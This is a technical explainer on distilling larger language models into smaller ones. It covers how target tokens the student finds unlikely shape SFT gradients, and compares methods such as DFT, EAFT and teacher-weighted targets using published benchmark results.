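# Training small models on text they find unlikely: gradient effects and the imitation of stronger models

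## How one model's text trains another

Knowledge distillation is a method for making a small language model behave more like a larger and more capable one. Developers collect the output of the stronger model, the teacher, and train the smaller model, the student, to reproduce it. An early application was machine translation, where Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, obtained a student that ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality. Ten years later the method is a common way to pass reasoning skills from large models to small ones, as Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) note in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*

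A teacher model's text differs from what the student model would generate, and the student assigns parts of it a very low probability. When trained on such text, the student sometimes learns a skill and sometimes gets worse. Understanding why requires knowing how language models compute probabilities and how the usual training methods use them.

### Probabilities, token by token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, describe the machinery in two parts. A neural network turns the prompt and all the tokens so far into a list of numbers, and a matrix turns that list into one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

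$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities add up to one, so raising one token's probability lowers the others' total by the same amount.

The model writes by drawing a token from this distribution, appending it and starting again. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product of token probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

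$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

where $y_{<k}$ stands for the tokens before position $k$. The negative log-probability of a single token is its surprisal. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat: a token at probability 0.9 has a surprisal of about 0.11 nats, a token at 0.001 about 6.9.

Long responses have tiny total probabilities whatever their quality, so researchers usually compare averages. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token. If ten tokens each have probability 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. Lowering one token's probability to 0.001 raises the perplexity to 2.19, and that token then accounts for 88% of the total surprisal. Ten tokens with a probability of about 0.46 each would also give a perplexity of 2.19, so perplexity alone doesn't show whether the surprisal is concentrated in one token or spread across all ten.

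Perplexity depends on both the text and the model. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, measured how unlikely six teachers' mathematical reasoning was under Qwen-2.5-7B. Average surprisal ranged from 0.55 to 1.36 nats per token, or perplexities of about 1.7 to 3.9. Summaries of legal opinions can have much higher perplexity for a student. In *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026), summaries by the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a perplexity of 19.3 for a 0.6-billion-parameter student and 9.7 for an 8-billion-parameter one.

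A student may be capable of writing a token even if it gives that token a low probability. At the start of a paragraph, for example, hundreds of words may be reasonable, so each gets a small share. *Mean-Field Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by comparing a token's surprisal with the average surprisal under the student's own distribution at that position, scaled by its usual spread. Yang and colleagues instead use the token's rank, counting how many other tokens have a higher probability under the student. A token with probability 0.01 may rank second or fiftieth, and the two cases differ a good deal in how foreign the token is to the student.

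### Copying text and copying distributions

The plainest way to train on someone else's text is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Developers gather prompts with target responses and adjust the student's parameters to lower the surprisal of the targets:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log p_S(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training examples, and $p_S$ is the student's probability. Either people or a teacher may have written the targets.

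A teacher can provide more than text, because at every position it computes a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) trains the small model on these "soft targets". It also divides the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax, and a high temperature flattens the distribution, giving less likely options more weight. Suppose a teacher gives "large" a probability of 0.5 and "big" 0.4. A sampled sentence contains only one of the two words, but the student can learn from the distribution that both fit. This method requires access to the teacher's probabilities, and comparing them token by token is simplest when both models share a vocabulary. Piskorz and colleagues chose teachers and students from the same model family for that reason. Training on the teacher's text requires neither its probabilities nor a shared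 vocabulary.

Both routes nevertheless lead toward the same goal. The usual measure of how far a student's distribution lies from a teacher's is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an average over text drawn from the teacher:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T}\big[\log p_T(y \mid x) - \log p_S(y \mid x)\big]$$

Splitting the average in two gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T}\big[-\log p_S(y \mid x)\big]}_{\text{SFT loss on teacher text}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T}\big[-\log p_T(y \mid x)\big]}_{\text{entropy of the teacher}}$$

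The teacher's entropy does not depend on the student, so lowering the SFT loss on teacher samples lowers the forward KL by exactly the same amount. The loss on each sampled response is an unbiased estimate of the forward KL plus that entropy. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, carry out the same derivation token by token and describe SFT as distillation with sampled tokens.

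The identity holds only when the training text is sampled from the teacher's own distribution, without further selection. Kim and Rush instead trained on the output of a search for the teacher's most probable translation. In their German–English experiments, that output had an average probability of only 1.3% under the teacher. Developers who keep only the teacher's correct solutions likewise train the student to match a filtered version of the teacher.

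Reverse KL swaps the two models, averaging $\log p_S - \log p_T$ over text drawn from the student. The swap matters most where the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher often writes. If a teacher divides its probability evenly between two tokens and the student gives them 0.999 and 0.001, the forward KL is 2.76 nats and the reverse KL is 0.69. As the student's smaller probability shrinks toward zero, the forward KL grows without limit, while the reverse KL never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. Forward KL, and therefore SFT on teacher text, heavily penalizes the student for finding tokens unlikely that the teacher often writes.

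Training is on-policy when the student writes the training text and off-policy when the text comes from anywhere else, so copying a teacher's text is off-policy. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. Practitioners usually pair this method with reverse KL, but Piskorz and colleagues treat the two choices as independent: the choice of writer determines the contexts in which the two models are compared, while the divergence is the measure used to compare them.

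### Learning from pairs of responses

SFT shows the student only what to write. Preference learning adds an example of what to avoid. A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, a preferred response $y^+$ and a dispreferred response $y^-$. The most common way of training on such pairs without a separate reward model is direct preference optimization, or DPO, from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. For each pair its loss is

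$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_S(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_S(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the student as it stood after SFT. Each fraction shows how much more or less probable a response has become since then, and the loss falls as the preferred response pulls ahead of the dispreferred one.

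A larger $\beta$ keeps the student closer to the reference. Before the first step the student equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.693. If training widens the gap between them by 10 nats, the loss drops to 0.31 with $\beta$ at 0.1, and widening the gap further would still lower it noticeably. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the same gap brings the loss down to 0.007, and the gradient from that pair is nearly zero.

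The loss depends only on the gap. The 10-nat gap may arise because the preferred response gained 5 nats and the dispreferred one lost 5, or because the preferred response lost 5 and the dispreferred one lost 15. In the second case the preferred response has become less likely, which Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement.

Rafailov and colleagues describe pairs in which the SFT model wrote both responses and people chose between them. A model can also make this choice. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes generating several candidates from each of the developers' own SFT models, scoring them with another model, gpt-oss-120b, and pairing the highest-scoring candidate with the lowest. Other datasets take the two responses from different people or different models. The design that needs the least work skips comparing the responses in each pair and always labels the stronger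 model's response as preferred.

*DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) compared several of these designs on the same prompts. When the student, Llama-2-7B-Chat, had written both responses in a pair, their log-probabilities under the student differed by 32 nats on average. When Gemma-2-9B had written one and Mistral-7B the other, the difference was 226 nats. Training on the student's own pairs raised its win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers with those of GPT-4, from 12.6% to 22.4%. Training on the Gemma and Mistral pairs, with Gemma's response always preferred, raised it only to 13.3%. Using text from other models does not by itself explain the smaller gain, since a second student, Llama-3.2-1B, reached 22.8% with its own pairs and 24.6% with pairs written entirely by Gemma.

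### Why a teacher's text is unlikely

A token's probability shows how unexpected it was for the student, but not why. There are four main reasons, and what we can expect training to do depends on the reason.

Style includes wording, layout and the phrases that connect one thought to the next. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had a 1.7-billion-parameter student solve mathematics problems and compared its log-probability for each token with that of a 4-billion-parameter teacher. The two differed by an average of 1.226 nats at style-related tokens and 0.347 at mathematical ones, a ratio of 3.5. Because the student wrote the answers, these figures show where the models disagree on its text, but not how unlikely the student would find the teacher's. There were also almost eight times as many mathematical tokens, so mathematics still accounted for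 most of the total disagreement across the two categories.

A teacher's style can still harm the student. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, trained Qwen3-8B on GPT-OSS-120B's solutions to programming problems, and the student's score on the contest benchmark OJBench fell from 18.75 to 8.73. They then had the student write connecting phrases such as "wait" and "but" within each solution, while the teacher wrote the parts that solve the problem. After training on this mixed text, the student scored 25.43. The student had also written the final answers, but that alone does not explain the result, because training on the teacher's complete reasoning with the student's final answers gave a score of 12.50.

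Unknown facts, meaning facts in the fine-tuning data that the student cannot produce beforehand, behave differently. In a sentence giving the year in which a little-known bridge opened, the student may predict every word except the year, much like the ten-token example with its one unlikely token. Rewording the sentence does not make the year more likely. Such facts are largely absent when two models share their pretraining. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version and found that 77.7% of the tokens the chat model wrote were also the base model's top choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. Words carrying knowledge were mostly among the tokens where the two models' top choices matched. A teacher with larger or different pretraining may state facts the student does not know.

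The student may also have learned every fact in a solution and still not take the step that solves the problem, for example by checking cases one by one where the teacher would use a symmetry. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) looked for borrowed steps in models that had already learned from a teacher. For each sentence such a model wrote on new test problems, they computed the average token probability (a geometric mean, the inverse of perplexity) under the teacher and under the student before training. Some sentences were much more probable under the teacher, especially early in a solution. The method identifies which model a sentence resembles, but it cannot separate reasoning from style. The early sentences, for example, include the marker that opens a block of reasoning as well as remarks about planning.

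Judgements are decisions about what ought to be said, such as whether to refuse, what to warn about and which consideration should take priority. In text, they are hard to distinguish from style. The 5–7% of tokens that shifted most in the comparisons by Lin and colleagues include greetings and list markers as well as "cannot" and "sorry", and a "However" may open a refusal or just join two sentences. *Imprinting* (2026) compares a teacher that accepts harm with one that avoids it, both built on Qwen3-32B, and finds that they diverge at about 2% of tokens. The most frequent of these are function words, punctuation and formatting, and no term related to harm or safety is among the top forty. The absence of such terms is unsurprising because the responses were worked solutions, but the divergence means that a difference in disposition can affect text on an unrelated subject.

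A rule of avoiding unlikely text would discard all four sources of surprise, losing useful reasoning along with unfamiliar phrasing. Measurements by Yang and colleagues also count against the rule. Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 47.6% on four mathematics benchmarks after training on text from the least surprising of the six teachers (0.55 nats per token) and 42.7% after training on the most surprising (1.36), but it did best, at 52.0%, with a teacher at 0.65. We can't tell from an average over tokens which kind of surprise the student learned from, so we have to ask separately whether a student can acquire a teacher's style, facts, reasoning and judgement by copying its text.

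## What an unlikely target token does to the training update

Supervised fine-tuning changes a student a little with every token of the target text, and the tokens the student finds unlikely usually change it most. At each step, the training program computes the gradient of the loss, which shows how fast the loss changes with each parameter. An optimizer then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A target token affects the loss only through the logits at its position, so its influence is easiest to see in the gradient on those logits.

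### The pull of one token

Let $y$ be the target token at some position and $p$ the probability that the student gives it. The loss at that position is the token's surprisal, and the softmax formula splits it into two terms:

$$-\log p = -z_y + \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

Differentiating the first term gives −1 for the target's own logit and 0 for every other logit. Differentiating the second term with respect to $z_v$ gives $e^{z_v}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$, which is the student's probability for token $v$. Together,

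$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z_v} = p(v) - \mathbf{1}[v=y]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[v=y]$ is 1 for the target token and 0 for all others. The gradient is thus the student's distribution minus a "one-hot" distribution that puts all the probability on the target. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the target's logit with a strength of $1-p$ and lowers every other logit with a strength equal to that token's probability.

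Suppose the student gives the target token a probability of 0.01 and a rival token 0.95. The training step pushes the target's logit up with a strength of 0.99 and the rival's down with a strength of 0.95. It also pushes down the logits of all other tokens, with a combined strength of 0.04. If the target had a probability of 0.95 instead, the upward push on its logit would have a strength of only 0.05.

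Suppose a target text has 100 tokens, 90 with a probability of 0.95 and ten with a probability of 0.01. The gradients on the target logits sum in magnitude to 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 for the likely tokens and 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 for the unlikely ones, so a tenth of the tokens supplies about 69% of the total. The unlikely tokens account for even more of the loss, 91%, because surprisal keeps growing as $p$ falls, while $1-p$ cannot exceed 1.

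Real training text shows a milder version of this. *InfoSFT* (2026) reports that when models answer mathematics and programming questions in their own words, their average token probability is between 0.905 and 0.936. The highest value is for Qwen-Math-1.5B on questions from NuminaMath-CoT, a large collection of worked mathematics solutions. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of only 0.80 for the collection's own solutions under Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Since the pull on each target logit is $1-p$, the average pull per token would be about three times as strong when training on the collection's solutions as when training on the student's own answers.

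The chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the parameters by multiplying the gradient with respect to the logits by a matrix that describes how each logit responds to each parameter. *ProFit* (2026) proves that the length of the parameter gradient is at least a constant times $1-p$ if the parameters can move the logits in every direction. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) measures the gradient across all parameters and finds that its size is roughly proportional to $1-p$. That paper studies reinforcement learning, but supervised training uses the same softmax.

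The 69% is a share of the summed pull, not of the update itself, because gradients from different tokens may add up or partly cancel, depending on their directions. The imbalance also fades during training. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) tracks an SFT run in which the logit gradients shrink as the target probabilities rise.

### Dynamic Fine-Tuning and the factor 1/p

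Multiplying each token's loss by that token's own probability removes most of the imbalance. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, arrived at this change by comparing SFT with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning the student writes a response $y$ itself, a reward function $r$ scores it, and the update makes well-scored responses more likely. The gradient of the expected reward, called the policy gradient, is

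$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla \log p_S(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

SFT uses a fixed response $y^*$ from a dataset instead. Its update can take the same form if we pretend that the student samples the response and then correct for how rarely it would have sampled that one:

$$\nabla \log p_S(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{p_S(y \mid x)}\, \nabla \log p_S(y \mid x)\right]$$

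Read this way, SFT is reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for an exact copy, a reward of 0 for anything else, and an extra weight of one over the probability. A target at 0.01 gets a weight of 100. Wu and colleagues concluded that unlikely targets make the gradient "excessively large", which destabilizes training and harms generalization. Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), cancels the weight with one changed line of code:

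$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_k \mathrm{sg}(p_k)\,\log p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of the $k$-th target token, and $\mathrm{sg}$, for "stop gradient", means that the factor is treated as a constant during differentiation. The gradient equals that of the simpler loss $-p$, and its pull on the target logit is $p(1-p)$. In the 100-token example, the ten unlikely tokens now supply 0.099 of the total pull of 4.374, or about 2%.

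Wu and colleagues tested the change by training five models on 100,000 solutions from NuminaMath-CoT. They scored each model on five mathematics benchmarks, sampling 16 answers per problem. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.92% before training, 18.01% after SFT and 31.58% after DFT. SFT sometimes lowered scores on the harder benchmarks. On Olympiad Bench, it reduced the same model's score from 15.88% to 12.63%, while DFT raised it to 27.08%. The other models also did better with DFT than with SFT, although Llama-3.2-3B, which had little mathematical ability to begin with, rose only from 1.19% to 3.24% with SFT and 4.65% with DFT.

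Part of the gain may come from a sharper output distribution. SFT made the least likely training tokens more likely but barely increased the share of tokens with the highest probabilities. DFT pushed many tokens to the top of the range and left others, mostly connecting words and punctuation such as "the", "let" and commas, at the bottom. The tests sampled answers at temperature 1, which leaves the student's probabilities unaltered, so a student that puts more probability on its first choice will make fewer random slips over a long solution, even if it has learned no new mathematics.

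The derivation above shows that the logit gradient is bounded, which contradicts the claim about excessive gradients. The slope of the loss with respect to the target's probability is $-1/p$, which grows without limit in size as $p$ falls. But the slope of the probability with respect to its logit is $p(1-p)$, so the slope of the loss with respect to that logit is $-(1-p)$. When the target's probability drops from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001, the size of this slope rises from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999. Over the whole vocabulary, the norm of the logit gradient is at most $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) and *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) both point out that the factor $1/p$ does not make this gradient unbounded.

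The factor describes how SFT differs from on-policy sampling. A student that gives the target a probability of 0.01 would write it about once in 100 attempts, so reinforcement learning could reward it only that often, while SFT presents it every time. Estimating the SFT gradient by sampling from the student would give wildly varying results, but SFT doesn't need that estimate because it reads the target from the dataset.

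Later papers have nevertheless repeated the claim. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, write that the gradient's size scales inversely with the token's probability. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, refer to "gradient explosion" and apply DFT's correction only to tokens below a probability threshold. Their training became volatile without this correction. But their method also lowers the probability of responses with below-average rewards, which ordinary SFT never does, so the volatility is not evidence about SFT.

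There are better arguments for DFT. Minimizing the loss $-p$ maximizes the share of target tokens the student would reproduce by sampling, so the loss is only slightly higher on a token the student has almost no chance of producing than on one it usually misses. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also proves that DFT optimizes a tighter lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective than SFT does.

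DFT's advantage over SFT varies with the set-up. Gan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 NuminaMath-CoT examples, and the average over their six benchmarks was 28.5% before training, 46.8% after SFT and 49.7% after DFT. DFT's lead was therefore 2.9 points, compared with 13.6 in the original experiment. The two experiments used different benchmarks, and plain SFT also performed far better in this one.

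### When unlikely tokens are the lesson

Whether to weaken unlikely tokens depends on what the student already knows. Li and colleagues studied this with a family of losses that contains both SFT and DFT:

$$f_a(p) = \frac{1-p^a}{a}$$

As $a$ approaches zero, $f_a(p)$ becomes $-\log p$, the SFT loss. With $a=1$ it is $1-p$, which has the same gradient as $-p$. The pull on the target logit is $p^a(1-p)$, which for positive $a$ is strongest at $p = a/(a+1)$. Applied to the 100-token example, the formula gives these values:

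| Loss | Pull at p = 0.01 | Pull at p = 0.5 | Pull at p = 0.95 | Share of the ten unlikely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a → 0 (SFT) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 69% |
| a = 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.050 | 58% |
| a = 1 (−p, as in DFT) | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.048 | 2% |
| a = 10 | about 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0005 | 0.030 | about 0% |

In mathematics, where target tokens had an average probability of about 0.8 before training, reducing the influence of unlikely ones helped. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 17.00% after SFT and 32.75% with the $-p$ loss. When Li and colleagues kept the SFT loss but dropped every token with a probability below 0.2, the model averaged 32.04%. With the 7-billion-parameter version, dropping those tokens gave 38.16%, compared with 36.51% for $-p$. So the improvement doesn't depend on the exact shape of the new loss. For the smaller model, the least likely 10% of tokens caused most of the harm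 from training on all tokens.

The result reversed on puzzles that the students had almost certainly never seen. Each puzzle shows a word drawn with text characters, and the student has to read it. Target tokens had an average probability of 0.07 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.01 for the three other students. After training on 40,000 examples, Qwen2.5-7B gave exactly the right answer in 35.20% of cases with the SFT loss and in none with $-p$. Its score on a measure that gives partial credit for similar strings fell from 44.92 before training to 10.15 after training with $-p$.

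The formula explains the failure, because at a probability of 0.01 the gradient of $-p$ is a hundredth of SFT's, and it stays small until the probability rises. The student therefore learns mostly from the few tokens to which it already assigns high probability. The large difference in the puzzle experiment comes from a single model, though, since the other three students reached only 0.60% to 1.34% with SFT.

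A test on seven languages with little training data, including Nepali, Wolof and Zulu, supports the same conclusion on more ordinary text. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 7.1% on a multilingual knowledge test before training, 11.5% after training with $-p$ and 16.1% after SFT. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 7.7%, 13.3% and 16.2%. In medical reasoning, where the average token probability was between 0.50 and 0.59, the two losses gave scores within two points of each other for each of the four students.

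Li and colleagues call this pattern a model-capability continuum: the more a student's pretraining has prepared it for the target text, the more it gains from a loss that gives less weight to unlikely tokens. They tested for the same shift in general instruction tuning, using about 140,000 examples and three sizes of Qwen2.5. A judge model compared answers from students trained with $-p$ against answers from students trained with SFT. After a correction for answer length, the $-p$ student won 41.0% of comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 49.6% at 7 billion and 57.5% at 14 billion. However, the runs differed in learning rate as well as size. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, was 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the smallest model and 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁶ for the larger two.

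Avoiding unlikely text is probably not the right rule for every small student. A general 3-billion-parameter model did better with plain SFT on broad instructions, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model with heavy pretraining in mathematics did much better with the $-p$ loss on mathematics. Preparation for the subject evidently matters more than the number of parameters. Developers can check this preparation before training by computing the average probability the model gives the target tokens. If the average is near 0.8, it probably helps to reduce the weight of unlikely tokens, but if it is near zero, it is probably better to keep their full weight.

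The advice can reverse depending on whether the targets are correct, which the average does not show. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on the 5,000 training questions of OpenBookQA, a science benchmark on which it already scored 82%. With the original answers, SFT reached 95.0% and $-p$ reached 93.4%. With some of the answers corrupted, SFT fell to 27.0% while $-p$ still reached 91.6%. A student that knows the subject loses little accuracy by ignoring surprising answers, and it gains a lot if many of them are wrong.

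Text from a stronger teacher may be closer to the clean case, because developers often keep only the solutions with correct answers. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained three students on 19,000 such solutions by Qwen3-235B, and SFT beat DFT in mathematics for all three. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rose from 43.8% to 66.5% with SFT but only to 55.3% with DFT. Based on the continuum alone, DFT should have worked better for a large model on mathematics. One plausible reason it didn't is that the surprising tokens in these solutions showed much of what the teacher could do and the student could not.

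When the student doesn't know a fact, the unlikely token is again what it needs to learn. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Wu and colleagues found that SFT raised the score from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%.

### Unlikely tokens and forgetting

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities unrelated to the target text, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlikely tokens cause this effect in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*. They trained models on MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems, and measured the average relative change in the models' scores on other benchmarks covering mathematics, science questions and database queries.

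The students trained on the same problems with different target text. The targets were the dataset's reference programs, the students' own rewordings of those programs, or correct programs the students had generated themselves. In a fourth version, called selective token masking, the whole reference program remained in the input, but the loss excluded every token with a perplexity above 2.5 (a probability below 0.4). These tokens made up 20% to 24% of the text.

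| Target text | Perplexity for Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B: other tasks | Llama 3 8B: MBPP | Gemma 2 2B: other tasks | Gemma 2 2B: MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference programs | 4.83 | −34.7% | −2.2% | −38.2% | −21.8% |
| Reworded by the student | 1.69 | −5.3% | −9.6% | −3.2% | −4.7% |
| Student's own programs | 1.16 | +3.1% | +1.6% | −8.1% | +5.7% |
| Reference, unlikely tokens masked | – | −0.2% | +3.2% | +0.4% | 0.0% |

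Llama's performance losses on other tasks rise with the perplexity of the text, and masking the unlikely tokens almost eliminates these losses in both models. However, training on the masked text did not change Gemma's score on the programming problems. With masking, Gemma's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, still rose by 7.8%.

It is harder to tell how much of the forgetting unlikely tokens cause. Masking a random quarter of the tokens already reduced Gemma's performance loss on other tasks from 38.2% to 8.6%, and masking the most likely quarter reduced it to 7.9%. The run without masking was also unusually destructive, since it made the student worse even at the task it was learning. With a learning rate 200 times lower, the loss on other tasks fell to 4.7% without any masking. Unlikely tokens still had an effect of their own, because masking them gave the best result in each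 of these comparisons. Masking only the tokens with a probability below 0.001, about 6% of the text, cut the loss to 2.9%.

The size of the change to the parameters only partly explains the forgetting, and the direction of the change evidently matters too. In Llama, training on the reference programs produced a change with a length of 17.75, and masking reduced it to 0.55. When Wu, Tam and colleagues instead used strong regularization, a set of methods for limiting changes to the parameters, the length was similar, at 0.54, but the model still lost 11.2% on the other tasks. In Gemma, the reworded programs changed the parameters about as much as the reference programs did but caused only a small fraction of the forgetting.

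The researchers also used Gemma 2 9B, a larger relative of the 2-billion-parameter student, to choose which tokens to mask. The student's loss on other tasks was 3.8% and its programming score fell by 7.3%, both worse than when the tokens were chosen using its own probabilities. A token that is easy for a 9-billion-parameter model to predict can still be hard for a smaller one.

### Uncertain students and contradicted ones

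A token may be unlikely only because many words would fit at that point. In the middle of a familiar phrase, however, the student may give 0.99 to a single continuation while the target text has another. Diao and colleagues separate the two cases by the entropy of the student's distribution,

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

which is high when the probability is spread out and low when it is concentrated. They call tokens with both low probability and low entropy "confident conflicts". One of their illustrations is a target text that has "truncated icosahedron" where the student strongly expects "ball". Such tokens form a visible cluster in text from outside sources. They are rare in text that the student has written itself, which is one reason why on-policy training forgets less.

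In a first experiment, the researchers masked the tokens in the lowest 15% on both measures, and most of the forgetting disappeared. Their full method, Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT), multiplies each token's loss by the entropy over the student's 20 most likely tokens, divided by $\ln 20$ so that the largest possible weight is 1. If the student gives 0.99 to a rival and 0.01 to the target, the entropy is 0.056 nats and the weight is about 0.02. If it divides its probability evenly among 20 tokens, the weight is 1. DFT would give any two equally unlikely targets the same small weight, however the student distributed the remaining probability.

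Diao and colleagues attribute the damage to the size of the gradient, which they describe as very large for confident conflicts and smaller where the student is uncertain. The derivation above gives little support to this explanation. If two targets have the same probability, the pull on the target logit is identical, and the whole logit gradient is at most 1.41 times as long in one case as in the other. The cases differ mainly in which tokens the update pushes down. It pushes many tokens down slightly when the student is uncertain, but in a confident conflict nearly all of the downward push falls on one token, the continuation that pretraining taught the student to expect in that context.

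The main experiment used the teacher solutions from Qwen3-235B. The mathematics scores below average the results on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GSM8K. The general scores average the results on a knowledge test, an instruction-following test and CLUEWSC, a Chinese test of identifying what a pronoun refers to.

| Student | Test | Before | SFT | DFT | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Mathematics | 68.3 | 69.4 | 63.5 | 69.3 |
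| | General | 81.1 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics | 43.8 | 66.5 | 55.3 | 65.5 |
| | General | 84.8 | 81.6 | 80.7 | 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B | Mathematics | 34.5 | 40.1 | 36.4 | 39.4 |
| | General | 76.6 | 70.6 | 68.2 | 72.7 |

EAFT scored within a point of SFT in mathematics and forgot less than SFT with every student. DFT, which weakens the updates from all unlikely tokens alike, forgot more than SFT in two of the three cases. This is some evidence against the view that low probability by itself causes forgetting, and it supports looking at the rest of the distribution.

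Most of the 4-billion-parameter student's forgetting under SFT came from one benchmark. Its score fell by 10.7 points on the Chinese pronoun test, 1.5 on instruction following and 0.6 on the knowledge test. In two further experiments with students of that size, EAFT again lowered the general score less than SFT did. After training on medical reasoning, the score fell from 86.1 to 84.5 with EAFT and to 81.3 with SFT. After training on the use of software tools, it fell from 81.1 to 77.5 with EAFT and to 74.8 with SFT.

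Confident conflicts also contain things worth learning. When Diao and colleagues removed the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy instead of giving them a small weight, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 65.6 in mathematics, lower than before training. They also warn against using EAFT to overturn something the student predicts confidently, such as an outdated fact. The warning should extend to judgement. If a student reliably starts its response by complying with a request that its teacher would refuse, the first word of the refusal is a confident conflict, and EAFT would weaken the update that could change the student's behaviour.

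Researchers also disagree about what to do with uncertain tokens. EAFT gives them the greatest weight, on the grounds that the student has most to learn where its predictions are uncertain. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) also combines probability with entropy, but it gives little weight to a region of high-entropy tokens that it treats as noise. It argues that when many words would fit, training the student towards one of them distorts the flexibility it acquired in pretraining. Both descriptions fit some tokens, since high entropy may mean that the student is missing something or only that several words would fit.

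### Using the teacher to sort the unlikely tokens

The student's distribution cannot show why a token is surprising, so methods that rely on it alone lose some useful text. For instance, Zhou and colleagues give less weight to whole examples with above-average surprisal, and later replace some of the most surprising ones with the student's own answers. This may remove correct solutions that are merely too hard for the student.

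A teacher's probabilities supply some of the missing information. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, replace the one-hot target with a mixture:

$$Q = p\,\delta_y + (1-p)\,\tilde{\pi}$$

Here $\delta_y$ is the one-hot distribution on the target token $y$, and $\tilde{\pi}$ is a blend of the student's and the teacher's distributions. Training resembles ordinary SFT when the student assigns $y$ a high probability, but the blend dominates the target distribution when that probability is low. The logit gradient is again the student's distribution minus the target distribution, which is now $Q$.

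The effect is clearest when the blend consists of the teacher's distribution alone, one of the tested settings. The pull on the target logit is then $(1-p)\,t$, which is the SFT pull multiplied by $t$, the teacher's probability of the target token. For example, if the student gives each of two target tokens a probability of 0.01, and the teacher gives one 0.8 and the other 0.001, SFT pulls on both with a strength of 0.99 and DFT with a strength of 0.0099. The new method, TARGET-SFT, pulls with a strength of 0.79 on the token the teacher finds likely and 0.001 on the other.

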